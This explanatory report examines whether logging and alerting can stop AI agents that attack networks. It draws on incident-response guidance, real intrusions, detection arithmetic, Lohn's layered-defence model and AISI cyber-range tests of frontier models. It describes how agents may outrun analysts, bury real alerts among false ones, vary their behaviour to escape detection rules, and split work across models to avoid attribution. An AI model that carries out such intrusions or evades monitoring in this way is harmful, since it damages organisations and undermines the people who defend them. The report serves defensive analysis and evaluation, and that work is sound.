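# AI agents against passive cyber defences: how logging and alerting can fail, and what the public evidence shows

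## What logging and alerting do, and how active defences differ

Organisations protect their computer networks by limiting who can log in, fixing known software flaws and monitoring activity. Monitoring relies mostly on logs, the records that computers, network equipment and cloud services keep of what happens on them. Software searches these logs and sends an alert when something looks wrong. This report calls logging and alerting passive defences because they record activity or warn about it but do not themselves stop an intruder.

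AI agents have made it unclear how much protection passive defences such as logging and alerting still give. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line, so it can choose and carry out many actions without a person directing each one. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting agents that attack networks, expect such agents to vary their behaviour until it no longer matches known warning signs, to work faster than human defenders can respond, and to attack many organisations at once. Checking these forecasts against real cases requires knowing what logs and alerts do, and at what point a person has to act.

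### One login, from event to containment

Suppose that at 3:10 a.m. someone signs in to a company's file server with the name and password of an accountant who is asleep. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the official American guidance on how to respond to such incidents. Its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, and gives a login attempt as its first example. Most events are harmless, and nothing yet distinguishes this login from the others.

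The server writes an entry in its log, a stored record of events on a computer, network or cloud service. The entry might hold the account name, the time and the address the connection came from. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to copy such entries constantly to a few central log servers, where software can group related entries from different machines. If the file server keeps no record of logins, or its records never reach the central servers, the later steps have no data to use.

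Software then compares the entry with detection rules and a profile of normal behaviour. This account has never signed in at night, so the software flags the entry. There are too many suspicious-looking events for people to check by hand, and the NIST guidance tells organisations to rely on tools that filter them down to a number people can read. These tools miss some real intrusions and raise false alarms, which are alerts caused by harmless activity. The guidance says to tune the tools until both kinds of error are at "acceptable levels", which implies that neither will reach zero.

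When recorded activity fits a rule or looks abnormal, the monitoring system sends an alert to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reads and investigates alerts and starts the response. This team may be in-house or outsourced.

An analyst now has to open the alert and decide whether the threat is real, since the accountant may be travelling or closing the year's books. Nelson and colleagues define an "incident" as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems, or that violates security policy, and they expect defenders to declare one only when the activity meets criteria set in advance. A single login is seldom enough to decide. The National Academies observe, in a chapter on improving security, that a hostile action against one system may or may not belong to a larger operation, and that decision makers need to know which. The analyst therefore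 looks for other odd logins, activity on other machines, and the same address elsewhere. Under the NIST guidance, teams should rank a declared incident against the other open ones by risk rather than handle them in order of arrival.

The last step is containment, which means cutting off the intruder, for example by isolating the file server or cancelling the stolen password. A team may delay this step to learn more, but Nelson and colleagues warn that the delay can be dangerous because the intruder may use it to compromise other systems.

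Recording, matching and alerting are the passive links. None of them changes what the intruder can do, and at eleven minutes past three the session on the file server is exactly as open as before. The first thing that can close it is a decision, by a person or by software with the authority to act. The links also work in series, so a break in any one of them lets the intruder continue even if all the others are in perfect order. (There is a way round the chain, and it matters more than one might expect: an outsider may notice the attack and tell the victim. The NIST guidance asks organisations to keep a channel open for such reports.)

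Most of these breaks occurred at a US federal agency in the summer of 2024. CISA, the US government's civilian cyber security agency, described the case in its September 2025 advisory *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement*. Intruders entered on 11 July through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing map data. Four days later the breached agency's endpoint protection, software that detects and sometimes blocks suspicious activity on individual machines, found one of their tools and raised an alert. According to passages of the advisory quoted by the security vendor Anvilogic, the agency did not observe that alert, and the intrusion went undetected for three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Federal Agency Compromised Via GeoServer Exploit, CISA Reveals* reports that the intruders broke into a second server on 24 July. Daily Security Review's *CISA Says Hackers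 Breached Federal Agency Using GeoServer Exploit* reports that the SOC saw alerts on 31 July and that isolation followed.

The software had raised an alert by day four, but it went unread, and sixteen more days passed before anyone acted on it. Some public-facing systems had no endpoint protection, according to ExecutiveGov's summary of the advisory, so those machines had no endpoint software to detect an intrusion. The agency had never tested its response plan, and the plan made no provision for letting outside responders in quickly, which slowed CISA's work. No account of the case mentions an AI agent.

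### The stages of an intrusion

The night-time login would be one event in a longer sequence. Intruders usually begin with reconnaissance, learning what the target runs and where it is exposed. They gain initial access through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. They then set up access that will survive a restart or a changed password, and seek accounts with wider permissions. They also move from one compromised machine or account to others, which is called lateral movement. Finally, they carry out their goal, such as copying data, encrypting it for ransom or shutting something down.

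The length of an intrusion may help defenders, because each stage inside the network can leave events in a log. The Belfer Center's *How Big Data and Network Monitoring Can Restore the Advantage to Defenders* argues that most attacks come at the end of a long campaign, so defenders who spot odd behaviour along the way can stop the campaign before the intruder profits. Nelson and colleagues caution that the signs of an intrusion may grow more obvious in its later stages, but by then the damage may be much larger.

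Lateral movement, a common stage of an attack, is hard to judge from a log because an intruder with a valid password produces much the same entry as the password's owner. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a study that set AI attackers against AI defenders, reports that every successful move to a new part of the network relied on credentials. It calls monitoring infrastructure the critical variable in those contests.

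That study, like much of the evidence about AI agents, comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack and defence exercises. Capture-the-flag challenges are a simpler kind of test, in which the attacker must find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the ranges that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was building, Ghanem (2025) explained why the institute wanted more than these challenges. They mostly run on one operating system, place a handful of machines on a flat network where each can reach all the others, and score only whether the attacker found the string. They also rarely include good defensive monitoring, although Ghanem said that an agent's ability to avoid being caught by a monitoring system was probably the first thing he would want to check. A range can separate machines with firewalls, mix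 operating systems, and include working detection tools, so that evaluators can see whether the agent triggers them.

Not every cyber range includes defensive tools. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes testing Anthropic's model on a 32-step range that runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to the post, AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tooling, and they do not penalise the model for actions that would trigger alerts.

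### Competing uses of "passive" and "active"

The phrase "active defenders" has no settled meaning. Lachow, in a policy paper for the Center for a New American Security, found no commonly accepted definition of active cyber defence, and later writers have not agreed on one.

Denning and Strawser derive their definitions of active and passive cyber defence from military air defence, where American doctrine describes active defence as direct action to destroy, nullify or reduce the effectiveness of a threat. On this reading, a defence is active because of what it does to the attack, whether a person or software carries it out. Denning (2013), in *Framework and Principles for Active Cyber Defense*, therefore counts many widely deployed measures as active.

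Robert M. Lee, an industrial security specialist, draws the line between passive and active defence elsewhere. Lee's *The Sliding Scale of Cyber Security* (2015) sorts security spending into five categories: architecture, passive defence, active defence, intelligence and offence. It advises organisations to invest in the earlier categories first, because a well-built network makes every later category cheaper and more useful. His *Threat Intelligence in an Active Cyber Defense (Part 1)* (2015), published by Recorded Future, defines passive defence as hardware or software that adds security "without consistent input from personnel". His examples are firewalls, antivirus and intrusion prevention systems, so a defence can block attacks automatically and still be passive. Active defence is people identifying and countering threats inside their own network, which includes an analyst who reads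 an alert and follows it up.

Others class the same analyst's work as passive. O'Reilly's *Engage Attackers with Active Defense* describes security operations centres as part of the passive model, which it says companies should leave behind. American defence officials have focused more on timing. In 2011 William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, complained of passive defences that offer "only after-the-fact detection and notification" (quoted by Lachow). His department's definition of active cyber defence from that year, reproduced in *Active Cyber Defense*, is a "real-time capability to discover, detect, analyze, and mitigate threats and vulnerabilities". By these descriptions, whether detection is passive or active depends on how quickly it happens. *Active Cyber Defense*, written by staff of the US National Security Agency, treats active defence largely as automating the response,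 which is close to the opposite of Lee's emphasis on people.

Active defence is also used to mean attacking the attacker, or "hacking back", though Lee and Denning both reject that definition. Hacking back is often illegal, as an article on the website CircleID (2017) points out, and it can hurt bystanders, because an intruder may route an attack through somebody else's machine and the victim may then retaliate against the wrong party.

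People who test AI models use "passive" in a different sense. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, contrasts "passive vulnerable systems" with environments that include active defenders, who can detect and counter an attack. Its use of "active" is close to Lee's, but its passive systems are targets that nobody is defending, and they may have no monitoring at all. An agent that takes over such a network has therefore not necessarily beaten a passive defence.

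This report uses Lee's definitions with one change. Lee's passive category includes both logging and alerting and tools that block attacks, but the argument about AI agents is mainly about logging and alerting. A firewall stopping an agent is not evidence that logging and alerting would have stopped it. This report therefore uses a third category, automated prevention, between passive and active defence. It covers software that blocks an action by rule or by model, with no person investigating the intrusion as a whole. Active defence means people or software inside the defended network that investigate an intruder and act to contain, mislead or remove it, and it excludes attacking back.

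| Measure | Effect on the intruder | Lee's class | Class used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, or rule that raises an alert | None | Passive, by his definition | Passive defence |
| Firewall, antivirus, intrusion prevention | Blocks single actions | Passive | Automated prevention |
| Software that isolates a machine when a rule fires | Cuts off one machine | Passive, by his definition | Automated prevention |
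| Analyst who investigates and cancels stolen passwords | Can end the intrusion | Active | Active defence |
| AI agent that does the analyst's work | Can end the intrusion | Unclear, since he wrote of "personnel" | Active defence |

The third row is debatable. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations let software automatically quarantine malware or move an infected machine to an isolated network. They rightly classify this as containment, but a rule that isolates the accountant's file server does not check whether the same intruder already holds two other accounts. The NIST guidance warns that a team that skips this check may underestimate the incident and leave it running undetected elsewhere. The last two rows differ from the third because they include investigating the whole intrusion.

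One endpoint protection program may keep a log, raise an alert and block a file, all within a second. Whether it counts as logging, alerting or active defence in a given case therefore depends on what it was set to do and what it did. The agency in the GeoServer case had such a program, but on 15 July it only raised an alert.

### What a record is worth when it stops nothing

An alert that nobody reads in time has failed as a warning, but investigators can still use the log behind it to establish the order of events, the machines involved in each and the flaw that let the intruder in. Nelson and colleagues describe logs as particularly important for preserving the information on which detection, response and recovery depend. Logs can do this only if they contain the right entries. CSIAC's *Addressing Both Sides of the Cybersecurity Equation* describes defenders who have more data than they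 can handle and still lack the critical items. Investigators also need entries that the intruder has not altered, which is a further reason to keep copies on a separate server.

Reconstructing what an intruder did makes recovery cheaper. A team that knows which three machines the intruder touched can rebuild those three and check the backups from the days before. But if a highly sophisticated intruder's methods remain partly unknown, the team may need to replace the hardware of every compromised system, according to the NIST guidance.

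Logs can also support defences beyond the network that produced them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues group countermeasures to attacking agents into four layers: delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities, defending targets, detecting attacks and disrupting attackers. They want governments to prioritise detection because sorting intrusions by urgency, adapting defences and taking down an attacker's infrastructure all depend on first identifying the attack. They add that policymakers have no empirical basis for judging how common such attacks are. Logs can help provide that evidence, even when nobody stopped the intrusions they recorded.

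Attribution, or establishing who was responsible, is harder. A log records accounts and addresses, but an intruder can use ones that belong to someone else. Comparing records from several victims or service providers helps investigators, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect operators of AI agents to spread an attack over several models, vendors and platforms, so that no single observer sees enough of it to identify who is responsible.

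Deterrence is the weakest of the four benefits, and it depends on identifying the attacker. Evidence can support a prosecution, which is one reason the NIST guidance gives for retaining it. Sharing detection methods also reduces what attackers gain from the money and effort they invest. With an AI agent, the threat of prosecution has to deter the person or organisation running it, but the victim's own log may show only a stolen account and a rented server.

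## Why an alert may not stop an AI agent

Some people expect AI agents to make failures like the one in the GeoServer case more common, for three reasons. An agent may finish before anyone reads the alert. Many agents together may set off so many alerts that analysts miss the one that matters. And an agent may behave in a way that no detection rule matches. A counterargument is that an intruder has to take many steps to reach a goal, and each step gives the defender another chance to catch it. Much of this reasoning is older than language models, and agents mostly change the quantities involved, such as how fast an intruder works and how many alerts analysts have to read.

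### An attack that ends before anyone reads the alert

Winn Schwartau, a security writer, developed what he called time-based security in *Time-based security explained* (1998) and in a book, *Time Based Security* (1999). His central condition, as Schwartau puts it in an article for Cyber Defense Magazine, is

P > D + R

Here P is protection time, or how long a safeguard delays an attacker. D is the time defenders take to detect the attack, and R is the time they take to respond and stop it. If P is greater than D + R, the defenders stop the attacker before they get past the safeguard.

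Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop whose window gives no protection, so P is zero. The alarm detects the break-in after one second, and the robbers expect the police to take two minutes, which leaves them 121 seconds. In another article, he calls this period exposure time and proposes it as the measure of a network's maximum risk. Designers of physical security already reasoned this way. Betts (1990), in *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, advised planners to work out the response time first and then the delay that each layer adds.

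Even when an attack is detected perfectly, it can succeed if the response is too slow. In February 2014, a hijacked Ethiopian Airlines flight landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning. The hijacker had told ground control what he was doing, but no Swiss fighter escorted the plane because the Swiss Air Force did not fly before 8 a.m.

Suppose an AI agent enters a company's network at 2 p.m. on a Saturday and needs four hours to find the customer database and copy it. Monitoring software raises an alert at 2:10 p.m., but the security team, like those at many companies, works only on weekdays. An analyst opens the alert at 9 a.m. on Monday, recognises the intrusion, and has the affected machines isolated by 11 a.m. If detection time (D) runs until a person recognises the intrusion, D is 43 hours, response time (R) is 2 hours, and the time the agent needs (P) is 4 hours. The agent finished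 39 hours before anyone opened the alert. Removing the software's ten-minute delay would not have helped, because the analyst would still have opened the alert on Monday morning.

If a human intruder needs two weeks for the same job, P is 336 hours. The staff, software and alert are the same, so D and R still add up to 45 hours, and the team removes the intruder about twelve days before the job would be finished.

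The security company Palo Alto Networks published a real comparison of this kind in September 2026. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who used autonomous agents to breach an enterprise network within hours. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts the time at under ten hours. A Japanese account, *2週間の侵入作業を10時間未満に圧縮* (ITmedia, 2026), reports an estimate that human operators would normally have needed about two weeks.

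Broader figures from 2026 are consistent with this, though they measure different intervals. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Report* (2026), based on more than 750 incidents, found that the fastest attackers went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes, four times faster than a year earlier. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, citing the same research, apply the fourfold increase to the fastest quarter of attacks, so it is weak evidence about typical attacks. Palo Alto Networks attributes the increase to AI and automation, but its announcement gives no separate figure for intrusions that agents carried out.

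Microsoft's annual security report, published on 1 October, found that AI had cut the time attackers need after a break-in for credential discovery, lateral movement and data theft from "days to minutes", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that Microsoft also found the median time from the discovery of a software flaw in the wild to a working attack had fallen well below 24 hours. That interval comes before the break-in, so shortening it leaves less time to fix software but does not change P, D or R. On 5 November, Microsoft also described an agent that went from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting data from a cloud service that stores secrets in five minutes. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* rightly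 cautions that this is one observed case and does not show how fast such intrusions normally succeed.

Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks both sell security products, and the intrusions their responders investigate are probably worse than average. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026. It warned that attackers can now find within minutes weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The warning supports the direction of change the vendors describe, but it concerns how quickly attackers find a way in, and the NCSC did not say how long the resulting intrusions last.

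Some agent intrusions also last for days. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which attackers handed intrusions over to agents. In one of them, according to Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, the agent ran about 800 commands in 140 active minutes, roughly one every ten seconds. But those minutes were spread over two days, and another campaign lasted twelve days. Schwartau's condition depends on elapsed time, and twelve days is long enough for a team that works only on weekdays to respond.

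Defenders can also slow an attacker deliberately. Andrew Lohn's *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026) notes that they can require human approval for risky actions, limit the speed of transfers or lock accounts. Some stages of an attack are hard to speed up anyway, because a deceptive email has to wait for its recipient, and encrypting a disk takes the same time whether a person or an AI agent gives the command. Lohn adds that attackers who could move fast often choose not to, because speed sets off alerts. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* likewise reports that agents' attacks can leave telltale bursts of activity.

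Automated prevention can block an agent without waiting for someone to read an alert. ITmedia reports that the agents in the ten-hour intrusion tried to plant a backdoor in the victim's infrastructure settings, but strict rules on changing the code blocked them. Eurasia Review argues from the five-minute case that systems should refuse unauthorised requests where the data is stored, before any investigator has identified a threat.

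Automating the rest of the response is harder. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says the difficulty is mainly organisational politics. An attacker can run an agent without caring what it breaks, but a defender who disconnects the wrong server is responsible for the outage. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports his advice to automate the lowest-risk actions first, which often means tasks that advise a person rather than change anything directly. This is sensible, but advice sent on a weekend has no effect until somebody acts on it.

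### A real alert among a thousand false ones

A team that works around the clock still has to open the right alert. Axelsson (2000) showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* why this is hard even with very accurate software. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rarely the thing it tests for occurs.

Take a network that records a million events a day, ten of them malicious. The detection software flags 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. It therefore produces about 10 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, and only about one alert in a hundred is real. In general, writing I for a malicious event and A for an alert, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alerts that are real:

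P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

With these numbers it is 0.00001 × 0.99 divided by (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001), or 0.98%. Raising detection from 99% to a perfect 100% would move the answer to 0.99%. Cutting false alarms makes far more difference:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | about 1,000 | 1% |
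| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | about 10 | 50% |

Axelsson imagined a small office with a few dozen users, a million log records a day, two attempted intrusions each affecting ten records, and one security officer with other duties. He concluded that a detector there would need a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. Even if only half the alarms were false, that might be too many. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most people would have lost faith in the detector by that point. He knew of no such experiments with security staff, so this part of the argument rests on an analogy.

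Agents affect this calculation by adding traffic. Suppose the team can read 1,100 alerts a day and 1,010 arrive. Attacking agents then start testing the company's public servers and set off another 1,000 alerts a day, so the team falls behind by 910 alerts every day. After five days, 4,550 alerts are waiting, and if analysts read them in order, a new alert waits more than four days. The extra alerts have therefore added more than four days to D, even though the software raised the new alert at once.

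The extra thousand alerts are genuine, so about half of all alerts now concern malicious activity, up from 1%. By Axelsson's measure the detector has improved greatly, but the team is worse off. Nearly all the new alerts concern probes that led nowhere, and each takes as long to read as the alert about the intruder who got in. In 2000 Axelsson doubted that hostile activity would ever grow as fast as ordinary log data. Cheap agents make that assumption less safe.

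The NCSC warned in November 2026 that organisations need strong operational discipline to avoid being overwhelmed by the volume, intensity and duration of automated attacks, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The incidents behind the warning included unavailable services and breached systems, but this does not establish that a flood of alerts caused any security team to miss an intruder.

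The arithmetic is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every event separately. In the example, an alert multiplies the odds that an event is malicious by 990 (0.99 divided by 0.001), which takes them from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. If a second alert concerns the same login session, and the two rules' errors are independent, the odds rise to almost 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of a real intrusion. Independence matters because an accountant working late from a hotel abroad may trigger both the night-time rule and the foreign-address rule for the same innocent reason.

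An agent that issues 800 commands gives defenders many such alerts to combine, and software that groups them by session can show an analyst one case instead of dozens of alerts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies", rules for deciding when to respond to such signals, as an alternative to acting on all of them or ignoring them. However, a fast agent may finish while defenders are still waiting for more evidence. AI systems that sort alerts might let a team handle more of them, but the team would also have to account for those systems' errors.

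### Behaviour that no rule matches

The examples so far have assumed that the software flags 99% of malicious events. Signature detectors compare events with known attacks, while anomaly detectors compare them with normal behaviour. Axelsson reviewed a large evaluation of signature detectors, run for the US defence research agency DARPA, in which the best system came close to the performance he required. But detection rates fell sharply when the evaluators used attacks that were new to the detectors. The anomaly detectors he reviewed can in principle detect new attacks, but they produced far too many false alarms.

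In their May 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to make both methods less effective. They describe three challenges for detection, and for each one they predict more than the evidence they cite shows.

The challenge most relevant to logging and alerting is that agents' behaviour changes. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect signatures of agents' attacks to be harder to establish and go out of date sooner, and they think there will likely be a significant gap in detection between conventional and agentic attacks. Defenders learn to recognise attackers by what they repeat. For example, investigators used reused code to connect Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame, three pieces of espionage and sabotage software that had looked independent. An agent that writes fresh code for each target would leave less repeated code to find. It might also stay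 below the thresholds of anomaly detectors, or pass for one of the legitimate AI agents that companies increasingly use to run their systems.

The report's evidence is that attackers have begun trying to evade detection with malware that uses a language model to vary itself. In 2025, Google's threat researchers documented PROMPTFLUX, malware containing an instruction for the Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. Ukraine's computer emergency team had earlier found LAMEHUG, which obtained its commands from a language model while running. Both cases show that malware can use a model to vary itself, but neither includes a measured drop in detection, and researchers found both programs. The report also acknowledges that malware that alters its own code is much older than language models.

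Agents also have recognisable habits. Dekel and Fakterman found that the attackers they tracked used standard tools and left distinct operational traces. Faisal mentions section headings and reasoning notes in the agents' scripts. Operators may learn to remove such traces, which would make the forecast more plausible. But an intruder with a new script still has to log in somewhere, find accounts with wider permissions and copy data, and rules that watch for those actions do not depend on the wording of the code. Microsoft's researchers said that none of the AI-assisted techniques in their 2026 report was a new method of attack.

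Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect attacks spread over several models, vendors and platforms to be harder to detect and attribute, and they have better evidence for this challenge. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones and colleagues split the writing of malicious code between two models and succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when they used the models in isolation. Attackers who targeted the Mexican government combined Claude Code with an OpenAI model, and another group used DeepSeek for reconnaissance and Claude for harder work. By contrast, Anthropic could detect the 2025 espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002 because the attackers ran it through Anthropic's own product.

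Using models from several AI companies weakens those companies' ability to detect an attack much more than it weakens the victim's. If one model chooses a target's file server and another writes the code that reaches it, the server records the same connection as if one model had done both, so a victim that keeps good logs of its own machines loses little.

The remaining challenge is handling many sophisticated campaigns at once. Security teams manage their queues partly by separating crude attacks, which need little attention, from skilled ones, which need a lot. Mittelsteadt and colleagues predict that computing power will soon replace skilled people as the main limit on skilled attacks, and that this sorting will become harder. They also worry that organisations share warnings within single industries and countries while agents attack across all of them. In support, they cite GTG-1002,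 which targeted around thirty organisations and kept a separate record of its progress against each, and Palo Alto Networks' observation that attackers with AI run reconnaissance and early break-in attempts against hundreds of targets in parallel.

That is good evidence of parallel attacks, but it doesn't show whether defenders have failed to sort them. Public bodies also have limits. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 required its support and 80 were nationally significant. These counts do not separate AI-run attacks from others, but they give a baseline for noticing a surge.

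### Many actions, many chances of detection

A long intrusion can help the defender because each action is another chance to detect it. AISI's range for testing Claude Mythos Preview has 32 steps, so as a rough illustration, suppose an agent must take 32 actions and the monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting each. The chance of missing all of them is 0.95^32, or about 19%, which leaves about an 81% chance of at least one detection. More likely than not, the first detection comes by the fourteenth action, with more than half of the work still to do. Over 800 actions, even a 0.5% chance of detecting each would give a 98% chance of at least one detection.

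The calculation assumes that missing one action does not make the monitoring more likely to miss the next. This is often untrue in practice, because an agent may do everything through one stolen account that no rule covers, or on machines that send no logs to the central servers. In the extreme case, the monitoring covers either the agent's whole route or none of it, and 32 actions give the same 5% chance of detection as one. In real networks, the chance lies somewhere between 5% and 81%, and using different tools to watch different kinds of activity moves it towards the higher figure.

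Agents can also try again after a failure. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, built his model to test whether layered defences can survive large numbers of attackers who do so. Worms and botnets repeat the same technique, so a target that withstands one copy usually withstands them all. Intelligent agents could vary each attempt, so more attempts would give them more chances of success. Lohn (2025) warned in *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* that layered defence may fail against adaptive attackers at large scale. The results of his model are more hopeful and suggest what it would take for such a defence to hold.

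In its simplest version, defenders rely on barriers alone. If each of n barriers fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts passes them all is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Ten barriers that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk from five attempts at about one in a thousand. Under the formula, keeping the risk that low against a million attempts takes 25 such barriers, which is 2.5 times as many barriers for 200,000 times as many attempts. Lohn's main result is that the number of barriers needed grows much more slowly than the number of attempts.

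A second version treats barriers as delays and expresses Schwartau's condition as a probability. Each barrier holds the attacker for a time τ, while defenders discover attackers at a rate λ. A single attack then gets through n barriers undiscovered with probability e^(−λτn). If discovery takes about as long on average as breaking one barrier (λτ = 1), 0.7% of attacks get through five barriers. If the attacker becomes ten times faster and the defenders do not, 61% get through. If both sides speed up by the same factor, the probability for any one attack stays the same, although faster attackers can also attack more often. Lohn says it is hard to predict how AI will change the relative speeds, so λτ, the most important number in this version, remains unknown.

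In the most realistic version of Lohn's model, attackers learn. An attacker keeps trying each barrier until it breaks, and it then stays broken for that attacker. In Lohn's example, there are 15 barriers, each takes 20 attempts on average to break, and defenders have a 5% chance of detecting the attacker at each attempt. An attacker then makes 285 failed attempts on average, and the chance of making that many undetected is about 1 in 2.2 million. With 100,000 attackers, the chance that even one succeeds is below 5%. Doubling the detection rate reduces that chance to about one in 100 million.

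The example understates the risk because it assumes every attacker has average luck, when some will break a barrier on the first or second try. At each barrier, an attacker in the example is about as likely to break through as to be detected first, so passing all 15 is roughly like winning 15 coin tosses in a row. About one attacker in 22,000 would do it, so four or five out of 100,000 should succeed, and the chance of at least one breach is 99%. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since adding seven barriers brings the risk back under 5%, and doubling the detection rate with the original 15 reduces it to about 1%.

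Lohn also assumes that attackers will not tell one another which barriers they have broken, for fear that defenders are listening. That is plausible for rival criminal groups but much less so for a thousand agents under one operator, since each agent could share its discoveries with all the others. The model also leaves out a benefit to defenders, which is that resetting a stolen password locks out every attacker who had stolen it.

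The assumption most relevant to logging and alerting is that detection ends the attack. When defenders in the model discover an attacker, they remove it and repair every barrier their logs show it broke. Mittelsteadt and colleagues draw on Lohn's work to argue that modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success, and they too describe each new attempt as an opportunity to identify and expel the attacker. If an alert does not lead to expulsion, the attacker stays inside and the barriers it has broken stay open.

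By the same arithmetic, 22 barriers keep the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through below 5% if every detection leads to removal. If the security team acts on only half of its detections, chosen at random, the chance of an attacker being detected and removed falls from 5% to 2.5% per attempt, and about 19 of the 100,000 get through. If the team acts on none, all of them eventually get through, however good the software is.

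Defenders also have to expel the attacker quickly, and in the model they do so immediately. In Lohn's example, the average attacker makes 285 failed attempts. The agent that ran 800 commands in 140 minutes could make that many in about fifty minutes, if each attempt took as long as one command. Even if the first attempt raised an alert, an analyst who opened it an hour later would be too late to stop the rest.

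## Simulated company networks at the UK AI Security Institute

In Lohn's model, whether layered defences hold depends on how reliably an agent breaks through each barrier and how often defenders catch it on the way. Both rates have to be measured in experiments. AISI spent much of 2026 measuring the first and published results from three cyber ranges. By December, two OpenAI models had solved the hardest range in every run they completed. None of the ranges had a security team, so the experiments give almost no information about how often defenders would catch an agent.

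### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, or range, with a 32-step attack chain. AISI said in July that experts build ranges of this type by arranging computers, services and security flaws into a chain of attack steps. They place the flaws deliberately, so a route to the end always exists. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out anything a company's monitoring might notice during the break-in. Folkerts and colleagues described the design of this range and a second one, Cooling Tower, in a paper that AISI published before the Mythos results.

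AISI mainly measures how many steps an agent completes, which shows partial success that a pass-or-fail score would miss. The steps may not be equally hard, so an agent that completes half of them has not necessarily done half the work.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Those three runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps and about four-fifths of its improvement over Opus 4.6. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. A run that stalls at step 18 would still be serious for a real company, because the intruder would keep whatever it had taken over until somebody removed it.

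AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the range in 3 of 10, becoming the second model to finish it. Ten attempts are too few to separate 3 successes from 6 with any confidence. If two equally capable agents made ten attempts each and solved nine in total, chance alone would put their scores at least three apart more than a third of the time.

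Cooling Tower gave clearer evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. It simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first Mythos checkpoint did not complete it, but AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack operational technology. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to monkfrom.earth, a personal blog, Cooling Tower has seven steps and GPT-5.5 never finished it.

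Results on both ranges also depend on how long AISI lets an agent keep trying. AISI sets this budget in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and allowed up to 100 million per attempt. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached that limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with a larger budget. On an undefended range, extra tokens add only expense and running time. Inside a monitored company, they would also mean more commands, more log entries and more time in which someone might notice the attack. The gains AISI measured from larger budgets may therefore be smaller on a defended network.

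By this point, AISI's shorter, self-contained tasks no longer distinguished between the best models. Six of these tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above that trend. AISI had written in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

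### No defenders and no penalty for alerts

An agent on The Last Ones whose actions would set off alerts throughout a real network could get the same score as one whose actions would set off none. The scoring therefore gives agents no incentive to use a quiet method instead of a fast one.

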